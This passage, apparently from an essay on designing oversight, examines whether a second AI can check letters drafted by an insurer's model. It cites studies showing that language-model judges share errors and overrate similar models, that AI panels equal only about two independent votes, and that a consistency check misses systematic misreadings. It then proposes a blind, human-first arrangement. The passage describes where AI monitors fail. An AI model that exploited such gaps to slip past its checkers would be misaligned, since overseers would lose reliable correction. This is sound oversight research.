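*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, describes an observational study in which hospital nurses did more than 90% of required double checks, but only about 1% of these were fully independent. In most cases the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications after double checks and 2.98 after single ones, though its researchers doubted that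 such a small difference mattered clinically.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the second check of medication "performative at best". This was partly because nurses didn't have the people or time for it. One also asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. She had a point, since a check that almost never finds anything is hard to take seriously.

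A second signature on all 100 letters would probably have the same result. I would rather have one overseer for most letters and a fully independent second reading of ten, chosen at random after she has finished. That takes 40 minutes a day.

### A second AI as the checker

A language model could read all 100 letters cheaply and wouldn't be attached to any of them. It also wouldn't have learned the handler's mistake about leaks, unless engineers had trained it on her ratings. If it read the policy itself, it might catch the letters she wrongly approves.

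But language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for differences in accuracy.

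An AI judge is therefore likely to be too generous. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overestimated models less accurate than itself, sometimes by a lot if they came from the same company as the judge.

Using several AI judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a panel of n judges is

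effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product information, and its 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. That panel beat its best single member, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best member on one dataset and worse on others.

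Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the AI panels. I suspect the estimate for people is too high. The "right" answer to each question was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people share would have counted as correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is the closest of these studies to the insurer's work. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote couldn't show which model that was.

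People often advise choosing a checker from a different company. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true. After adjustment for the models' tendency to judge claims true too often, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. If their errors had been independent, both would still have accepted 9.3%, because each model was often wrong.

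Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' judgements from their internal activity. By this measure, models from different families had less correlated errors, but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, only slightly less than the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. The insurer should therefore consider a checker's accuracy first and its family second.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The insurer could ask each model separately whether the policy covers a claim and whether it excludes the same claim. If a model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and the letter should go to a person. But a model that consistently treats slow leaks as excluded will answer no and then yes, and will pass the check.

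People may also be less careful when a machine is checking. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* describes an experiment in which people who saw a robot's inspection work found fewer defects. Some AI models may have a similar problem. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 became much less accurate when it expected other AI agents to agree with each other, though another model wasn't affected.

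The safest place for the AI is therefore after the overseer. She approves or rejects each letter without seeing the AI's verdict, and if it objects to a letter she approved, the letter goes to the claims manager. The AI can then stop errors but can't get any approved. The checking AI's engineers shouldn't be the ones who trained the letter-writing model. Sandhu made much the same point in 1990, arguing that if a company automates both the preparation and the approval of payments, one programmer shouldn't be able to change every step.

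None of these studies tested an AI checker on a model that one person had trained, so the insurer should include its AI checker in the seeded-error test. It is important to measure how many of the overseer's misses the AI catches. If she misses 24 of 120 errors and the AI catches 15 of those 24, it is a useful addition even if it misses more errors overall than she does.
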